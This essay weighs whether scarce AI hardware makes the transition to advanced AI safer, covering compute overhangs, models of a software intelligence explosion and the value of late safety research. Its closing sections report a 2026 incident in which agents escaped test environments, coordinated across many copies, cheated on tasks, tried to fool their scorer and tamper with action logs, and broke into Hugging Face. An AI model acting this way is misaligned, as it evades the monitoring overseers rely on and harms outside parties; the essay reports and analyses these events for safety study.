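The objection would be weaker if a chip shortage also slowed the search for better algorithms, because C would then stay high. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined this by listing 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute its experiments took and noted how powerful the hardware was.

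He then asked how many of the 36 innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, or one standard server.

The Transformer is one of the improvements that needed little compute. Its inventors used a single machine with eight GPUs and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so the limit on hardware would have ruled it out.

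The study leaves out some of the computing power that research uses. Papers report the experiments that worked, and researchers may have used far more on those that didn't. Large-scale tests often came later, in other papers. Barnett could not include secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he did not look at later stages of training. But researchers short of chips would use them more carefully, so a limit might hinder them less than the count suggests.

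The compute needed to develop algorithmic improvements has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical improvement will take around 1,000 H100s to develop, and a limit of eight would be a much bigger obstacle.

The count also treats all 36 improvements as equally important, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress to two changes. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its 352-fold gain was at about 300 times the compute its inventors used. Researchers with very few chips might come up with the next such design, see a modest gain in a small test and abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably, while Barnett concludes that limits alone probably wouldn't. Both could be right if scarcity makes it harder to recognise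 and use good ideas than to have them.

Neither kind of limit exists now. The large developers have hundreds of thousands of chips for experiments, and AI systems increasingly help run those experiments. A shortage that makes customers wait for chatbot access is nowhere near severe enough to stop C from falling.

### Clusters too small to watch

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how falling hardware requirements could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which inspectors could monitor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. If the requirement keeps falling, developers could train an equally dangerous model on clusters small enough to escape monitoring, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer GPU.

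Barnett gives no date for this, but we can estimate one. A training run that fills 100,000 GPUs today would fit on one GPU after about ten years of threefold annual gains, five years of tenfold gains or just under three years of sixtyfold gains. I don't trust any of these dates, since chess programs seem to have a limit below which only more hardware helps, and language models need a lot of memory. But a run that fits on a few hundred GPUs would already cause trouble for inspectors, and that would come much sooner.

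Several small clusters might also work together over the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that this could force governments to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Running a finished model takes even less hardware, and Barnett points out that a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. He also classifies the ways of losing control by how hard they would be to undo. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. Losing track of chips is also difficult to reverse, but a government that finds too many in circulation can at least try to collect them.

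So Barnett's plan for restraint would restrict research into more efficient AI as well as large training runs, to make the hardware scarcity last longer. Advancing software early is the opposite policy, although it also starts from the idea that scarce hardware makes AI safer and tries to use the scarcity while it lasts.

### Who benefits first, and how suddenly

A defender can still argue that efficiency helps the largest developers first. They have the most researchers and can apply a new method to the most chips as soon as they discover it. A group with a hundredth of their compute can't train the same model until algorithms have improved a hundredfold. That would take about four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and a little over one at sixtyfold. During that time, the leading developers could use their own AI to find and fix the weaknesses that a more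 reckless group might exploit.

The delay helps against thieves, terrorists and careless imitators, provided the leading developers keep their methods and weights secret. It does not help if the danger comes from the leading developer's own AI, because the organisation already running the dangerous system is the first to benefit from a lower C, and R rises there first.

The other reply is that steady gains cause no jump, because developers who use each improvement immediately leave no large store of unused efficiency. Historical data give this some support. When Ho and colleagues looked for sudden accelerations in AI capability, the largest they found was in spring 2024, when the yearly rate of improvement roughly doubled, which was a big change but one people had time to notice.

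The Transformer's gains also arrived gradually, even though the idea appeared in a single paper. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years, because developers had to build the larger computers on which it did best. Large data centres now exist, so developers could get most of the gain from a similar idea as soon as they had retrained their models. Gains that would have taken six years to arrive after 2017 might now take a few months.

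If C halves ten times at a steady pace, R rises about a thousandfold, just as it would if C fell by the same total amount at once. Gradual progress would give people more time to prepare for the extra copies but wouldn't reduce their number.

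## Can AI keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips?

Scarce hardware gives people time to adjust only if the number of AI copies grows slowly. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but AI systems that can do AI research might get more out of existing chips. If they do this fast enough, a transition that begins with no overhang can still be abrupt, and advancing software early adds little safety.

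In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software and progress accelerates, even though the stock of chips stays the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and just enough chips to run one copy of an AI that is as good as one of them. The overhang ratio R is 1, and the copy adds a thousandth to the company's research labour. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in a 2025 report for Forethought that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, the same chips can run about 1,000 copies after ten doublings, or five years. AI then does half the research, and its share keeps rising. The outcome then depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

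### The feedback loop and the number r

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which AI systems write research papers that make AI more efficient. Each AI writes one paper a month. At first there is one AI, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. Two AIs need three months to write 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In practice, progress would slow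 as it approached physical limits.

The returns parameter, r, expresses the difference as the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. In the simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

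| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even in the top row, five doublings in 300 days would raise R from 100 to 3,200 with no new chips. So an r below 1 rules out runaway growth, but it doesn't guarantee a gradual transition if progress is already fast when AI takes over the research.

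### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

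Eth and Davidson thought these figures were too low for AI as a whole, because the figures exclude improvements made after the main training run and count only efficiency, while better software also gives AI new abilities. They guessed that the true value was between 1 and 4. But researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments throughout this period, so Eth and Davidson lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" but said that nobody could be confident either way.

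*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI took over all AI research and r stayed at those levels, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This assumes that no other bottleneck appears, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on several possible bottlenecks as mixed or missing.

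### How fast and how far could it go?

The most detailed forecast comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulate what happens after a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's research labour rises 900-fold, and its computing power stays fixed. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

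| What they had to estimate | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace for each doubling of researchers working in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year's total gains from chips and software at the recent pace. They assume that half of those gains came from software, so making three years of progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. In about 40% of their simulations, three years of progress happens within four months, and in about 10%, ten years does.

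The ranges come largely from judgement. For r, Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch's 1.4 and double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it to 4 for improvements after training, then lower it to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware makes available, and finally to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. Any of these steps could be far off. They then allow for a threefold error in either direction, which alone implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

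The simulation also shows less runaway growth than its name might suggest. With every input at its median, software initially doubles about every 11 days. The doubling time shrinks to just under 10 days, then lengthens as r falls below 1 after about eight doublings. Software doubles about 26 times by the end of the year, which amounts to a little over three years of overall progress. Nearly all of this progress comes from the eightfold jump at the start. The loop adds only about 17% to the pace before progress begins to slow.

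For the argument from scarce hardware, the initial jump may matter more than r, and it depends on having enough chips to run the AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden consider a company with about 1,000 researchers and enough hardware for about 900,000 human-equivalents. If the same company could run only 900 copies at human speed, its research labour would not quite double. By the simple formula they use as a check, software progress would then speed up by about 20%, compared with 15-fold for all 900,000. So scarce hardware slows the start if the first AI researchers need a lot of hardware to run, but if they need as little as today's models do, the jump comes at once.

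Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They are least sure how far software can improve. Part of that estimate comes from comparing AI with people. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, while they assume that training the first automated researcher would take 10^28. The rest of the estimate is a list of guesses about how much better an AI could learn than a brain does. They also assume that progress follows smooth trends, so they leave out sudden new approaches to AI and sudden dead ends. Earlier AI may find the easier improvements before full automation, but a version of the model that allows for this gives similar results.

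Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates they cite, guesses that if such progress raised effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) a millionfold, a company might be able to run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Six years of progress at the recent pace would produce that increase. A company running 30,000 copies as researchers could then run 30 million on the same chips.

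### Would a shortage of experiments stop it?

The strongest objection is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. If a company has a million AI researchers but can test only a hundred ideas at a time, most of those researchers will be waiting. Each further improvement will also take more tests as the easy ideas run out.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function, which gives the output from two inputs that can partly replace each other:

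Y = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p).

L is the amount of thinking that people or AI put into AI research, K is the compute available for experiments, and Y is the speed of software progress. All three are 1 at today's levels. The weight on thinking, a, is 0.5 here, and p measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K = 1 the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/p). For p = −0.2, that ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At p = 0, the formula becomes √(LK), which has no ceiling.

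| p | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that p is 0, so its 60% and 20% figures don't account for a hard ceiling of this kind. The table also slightly overstates the AI researchers' contribution, because it keeps K at 1 while L grows. On a fixed stock of chips, a company has to take chips from other work to run its AI researchers, and that work may well be experiments.

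Economists estimate p from how companies respond to price changes. If companies quickly switch to machines when wages rise relative to the price of machines, the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1%, and p equals (σ − 1)/σ. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7, which makes p about −0.4. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used that figure as an example and concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

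### Estimating p for AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on wages, staff, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They got a σ of 2.58, which makes p about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling.

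They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. Under this assumption, σ was about −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from it. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same data can support either a software explosion or a complete bottleneck, depending on what counts as an experiment.

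The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI split its spending between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the more optimistic version, σ stayed well above 1 in most of their checks, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That would bring back a ceiling, though a high one.

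Interviews with researchers point to a weaker bottleneck. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecasting project AI 2027 asked AI researchers how they would cope with a tenth of their compute, and they expected to progress about 40% more slowly. If the next tenfold cut slowed progress by the same proportion, a researcher with a hundredth of the compute would still work at 36% of the usual pace. A hundred times as many researchers sharing the same chips would then get up to 36 times as much done, less whatever they lost by duplicating one another's work. But these are guesses by people who have never worked under such limits, and they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold or millionfold cut.

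### Why economy-wide figures may mislead

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economy-wide estimates of p run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at about 2 to 100 times its current speed. He finds the lower caps hard to believe. He argues that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, catch bugs before they waste a run and optimise every part of the system. He thinks this would surely make progress more than ten times as fast, which would rule out any p below about −0.3. A sceptic could deny that progress would speed up that much, and Davidson accepts that this reply deserves exploring.

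His point that the estimates measure a different kind of labour seems stronger. Economists measure what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind, but in a software explosion the workers also get smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Most of the estimates also come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data.

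Davidson also argues that K should stand for the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because those models grow too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, making such experiments scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving.

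Part of that improvement may have depended on bigger computers, as the growing advantage of Transformers suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that example, AI soon stops improving if the stock of chips stops growing, however many good ideas AI researchers have. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying larger ones. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that improve AI without more compute.

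Davidson guesses that p lies between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value matters little early on, but with 900 times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast as today if p is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if p is 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the recent pace, a rise that large would take about five years.

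Training time could also slow the loop, since a large training run can take three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and their headline probabilities changed by at most two percentage points. That version assumes that developers can keep shortening training as progress speeds up, which nobody has shown.

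### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop was in 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score. On their figures, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For that higher score to lead to another 1% gain in efficiency, each full point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing.

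They then compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic staff who took part in a company survey said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

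Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, although it seems to be getting stronger. Both the threshold and the 9% estimate could easily change. The researchers assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as Epoch guesses for the whole of training, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains and salaries are only part of the cost of research. If labour accounts for a third of the research effort, a fourfold gain in labour adds only about 3% a point.

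People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but an AI can write many lines without adding much to research.

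Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, collect other figures published by the companies. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with the rest, but the example shows how much the tasks that still need people can limit the overall speedup.

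*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model. Better efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while better capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so if an AI lacks good judgement about which experiments to run, a thousand more copies of it would not make up for that. The model leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about p.

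There is some evidence that AI is improving at such judgements. Anthropic compared how its researchers and its models chose the next step in AI research. Its best model in April 2026 did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

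Chan and colleagues say that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for an explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently considers that work worth the chips. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures comparing what any laboratory spends on running AI for research with what it spends on experiments and staff. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

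## Are lessons from early failures worth the time lost?

If AI can speed up its own development on existing chips, people may have only a short time to learn from its failures. The argument from scarce hardware works only if that time is very valuable, because its fourth premise is that a gentler transition is worth the preparation time people give up for it.

### Trading a year now for half a year later

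This trade-off came up in a 2023 forum debate about whether people who worry about AI should avoid speeding it up. One participant suggested that making AI a year more advanced today might bring the most dangerous systems forward by only half a year. Later progress depends on companies raising money, buying chips, training staff and building products, and better models today only partly speed up that work. An early advance also uses up improvements that somebody would have found later anyway.

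Suppose AI will be advanced enough in four years to show researchers how dangerous systems behave, and will itself be dangerous in ten. If developers hurry, it reaches the first point in three years and the second in nine and a half. People then have one less year before the first point (an early year) and an extra half year between the two points (late years). In the table, v is the number of early years that one late year is worth.

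| v | Total without hurrying (4 early years, 6 late) | Total with hurrying (3 early years, 6.5 late) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 28 | 29 |
| 10 | 64 | 68 |

Hurrying is worthwhile if v is above 2. When v is 10, hurrying adds the equivalent of four early years, or about 6% of the total.

The break-even point depends heavily on how far the end date moves. If a year of hurrying brings it forward by a years, people lose one early year (T) and gain 1 − a late years (G), so the condition v × G > T becomes

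v > 1/(1 − a).

If a is 0.2, v has to be above 1.25, and if a is 0.9, it has to be above 10. If a is 1, no value of v is enough. In the same debate, someone from AI Impacts described preliminary data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance did not seem to slow later progress. If that pattern holds, a would be close to 1, but the dataset was small and nobody had analysed it rigorously.

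The participant who suggested half a year did not recommend hurrying, because they thought faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In their view, the time gained later only partly made up for what was lost. They accepted that hindsight might show the opposite if safety research turned out to achieve little before there were dangerous systems to study.

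### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

There are good reasons to think a late year of safety research is worth more than an early one. Researchers will have real systems to test, more colleagues once the danger seems close, and AI that can do some of the research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

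Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds this idea into a model of when to launch superintelligent AI. He starts with the cost of waiting. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and represents this as a constant 2.5% risk of death each year. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, therefore raises their life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, satisfies

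(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces x quickly enough. Suppose x is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the 2.5% risk of dying in the meantime. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 9.4 years in this case. By then x is about 19%, and another year would reduce it by less than 2 points, too little to justify waiting. If people value later years 3% less for each year of delay, the best delay is 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

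In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can examine the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists, and in several of his scenarios it is also worth speeding up before then to reach this period sooner.

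Bostrom assumes the rates of progress in his model, so it shows what follows if late time is more productive, but not that late time is more productive. The model also relies on a deliberate pause, whereas in the argument from scarce hardware, a chip shortage slows the transition whether or not anyone chooses to wait. Bostrom notes that any developer's lead is only a few months, and that a pause by the leader alone would end when a competitor caught up. He also thinks people can influence the length of the pause more than the date AGI arrives. Someone who accepts his model therefore has more reason to work on making a pause possible than on making AI arrive sooner.

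Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk who counts Bostrom as a major influence, criticizes the paper in *Full speed ahead!* for considering only people alive today and leaving out what they want for future generations. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a gamble, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

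Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström thinks this lets him disown the conclusions while policymakers act on them. Bostrom originally planned to also analyse the risk to humanity's survival, but he warns in the forum version that this work "might never get done".

The criticism weakens Bostrom's case for "swift to harbor" but not his case for "slow to berth", so one can reject the first and keep the second. If human extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all future lives, then ordinary deaths during a delay are a weaker reason to hurry. But safety researchers would still learn faster with a real system to study, no matter whose lives count.

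### Work that has to happen in order

Some safety research may be impossible to compress into a short period at the end. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares imagines an AGI alignment project that takes 1,000 person-years. 180 people could do 900 of those in five years, by working in parallel on five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

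If AGI is 26 years away, the project has just enough time to succeed. If hurrying brings AGI forward by two years, the project fails, even if hurrying also gets all 900 years of the other work done. This is true for any value of v. The condition v × G > T assumes that one kind of time can always be exchanged for another, but in this example it can't.

Soares thinks theoretical work is mostly hard to divide among many people. A field often has to build on flawed ideas for years before someone finds better ones, and sometimes that takes a new generation of researchers. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide, but he doubts it is the bottleneck.

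Some readers replied that engineering is much easier to divide than mathematics, as the rapid technological progress during wars suggests, and that people reason badly about complicated systems without experiments. The response was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought a complete theory might be unnecessary, because safety could stay ahead of ability if researchers made today's AI safe enough to help with the next generation and repeated this each time. That seems possible if takeoff is slow, but it would fail if a single generation improved too much.

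AI might also speed up the sequential work. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in ten months. But adding AI researchers helps less than making them faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one, and that more researchers help only if they can divide the work usefully. The same limit slows research that makes AI more capable, so it might also give people more time. The harder problem is that people would have to trust an AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy.

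Yudkowsky and Soares have another objection, which applies even if there is plenty of time. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and that nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. Encountering smarter systems earlier doesn't supply that knowledge. A company could learn to catch each kind of misbehaviour after it happened and still not know what caused it.

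Passing a safety test can also be weak evidence that a system is safe. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time. The tests in his model can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

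### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents failed an unplanned test of this kind. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents got out of their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

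The break-in lasted about four days. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the agents took three partial sets of solutions to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. It calls the incident the most severe of its kind that it has found among its models.

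The first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to fool the system that scored their work, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

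OpenAI also changed its understanding of the break-in. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated it mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The obvious lesson in July was to build stronger test environments. By late August there was a second lesson, about why the agents had tried to get out, and it took outside investigators to uncover much of the evidence for it.

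OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its staff saw agents leaving their test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). At one point the agents' messages overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and restricted the service, but didn't realise how much the agents were doing. The company later admitted that it could have responded sooner to the early signs.

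### What kept the harm small?

There is little sign that a shortage of chips limited the damage, so this case does little to support the argument from scarce hardware. If each agent needed 10 H100s, probably a generous estimate, 1,200 agents would need 12,000, or less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The agents were already running on OpenAI's chips, so they didn't have to find any of their own. Their number probably depended more on how many tests OpenAI was running than on how many copies its hardware could support.

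Limited ability is a more plausible explanation, but only a partial one. The agents were capable enough to break into a real company, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained disguised actions. But the investigators didn't see the agents succeed in altering past records, and more capable agents might have stayed hidden for longer.

The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, a good score, and the data they took was useful mainly for that. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, found this slightly reassuring, writing in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was trying to cheat on a test, not to take over the world. If 700 agents with the same abilities had tried to destroy data or demand a ransom, they could have done much more harm without any more hardware.

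People stopped the intrusion, but only on its last and busiest day, after Hugging Face's own security staff and AI tools caught it. The team then had trouble reconstructing the attack because the safeguards on leading Western AI models couldn't distinguish responders from attackers and blocked the team's requests. The team used a Chinese open model instead.

The published evidence does not establish how much each of these mattered. Nobody has repeated the test with more chips, more capable agents or slower defenders. The outside investigation looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe it deceived them, but they can't be sure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation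 would need access to all the models involved, complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data. Researchers could then try to reproduce the behaviour, and remove parts of the training data to see what caused it.

### What changed, and whether it held

The incident changed what companies were willing to do. OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models and helped organise an open letter of warning from the industry, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In September it proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It later gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.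 That access also helps it meet its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

By November OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses and training them without live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

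Other laboratories responded less clearly. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their systems had also acted without authorisation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its new advanced models by six weeks, but told reporters that the delay was unrelated to any incident. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and asked a court to order better safeguards.

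Those 80 incidents don't show that OpenAI failed to learn from July, because the public reports don't make clear how many happened afterwards. The same is true of the takeover of a German wiki page by a different group of OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover when evidence of it came out in early September, which suggests that outsiders cannot learn from failures unless companies report them.

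The clearest later test came on 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, when a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. Containment had failed again, but this time OpenAI's monitors caught the model, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. After the first signs of trouble in May, the agents had kept going for weeks. OpenAI seems to have become better at noticing failures, although one case is not much evidence. The company did not claim that its new test environments were impossible to escape.

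Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that relying on better security alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new weaknesses if they still have the same motives. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's own report on the incident. He thought the company had some good practical plans but wrongly saw the problem as mostly a practical one.

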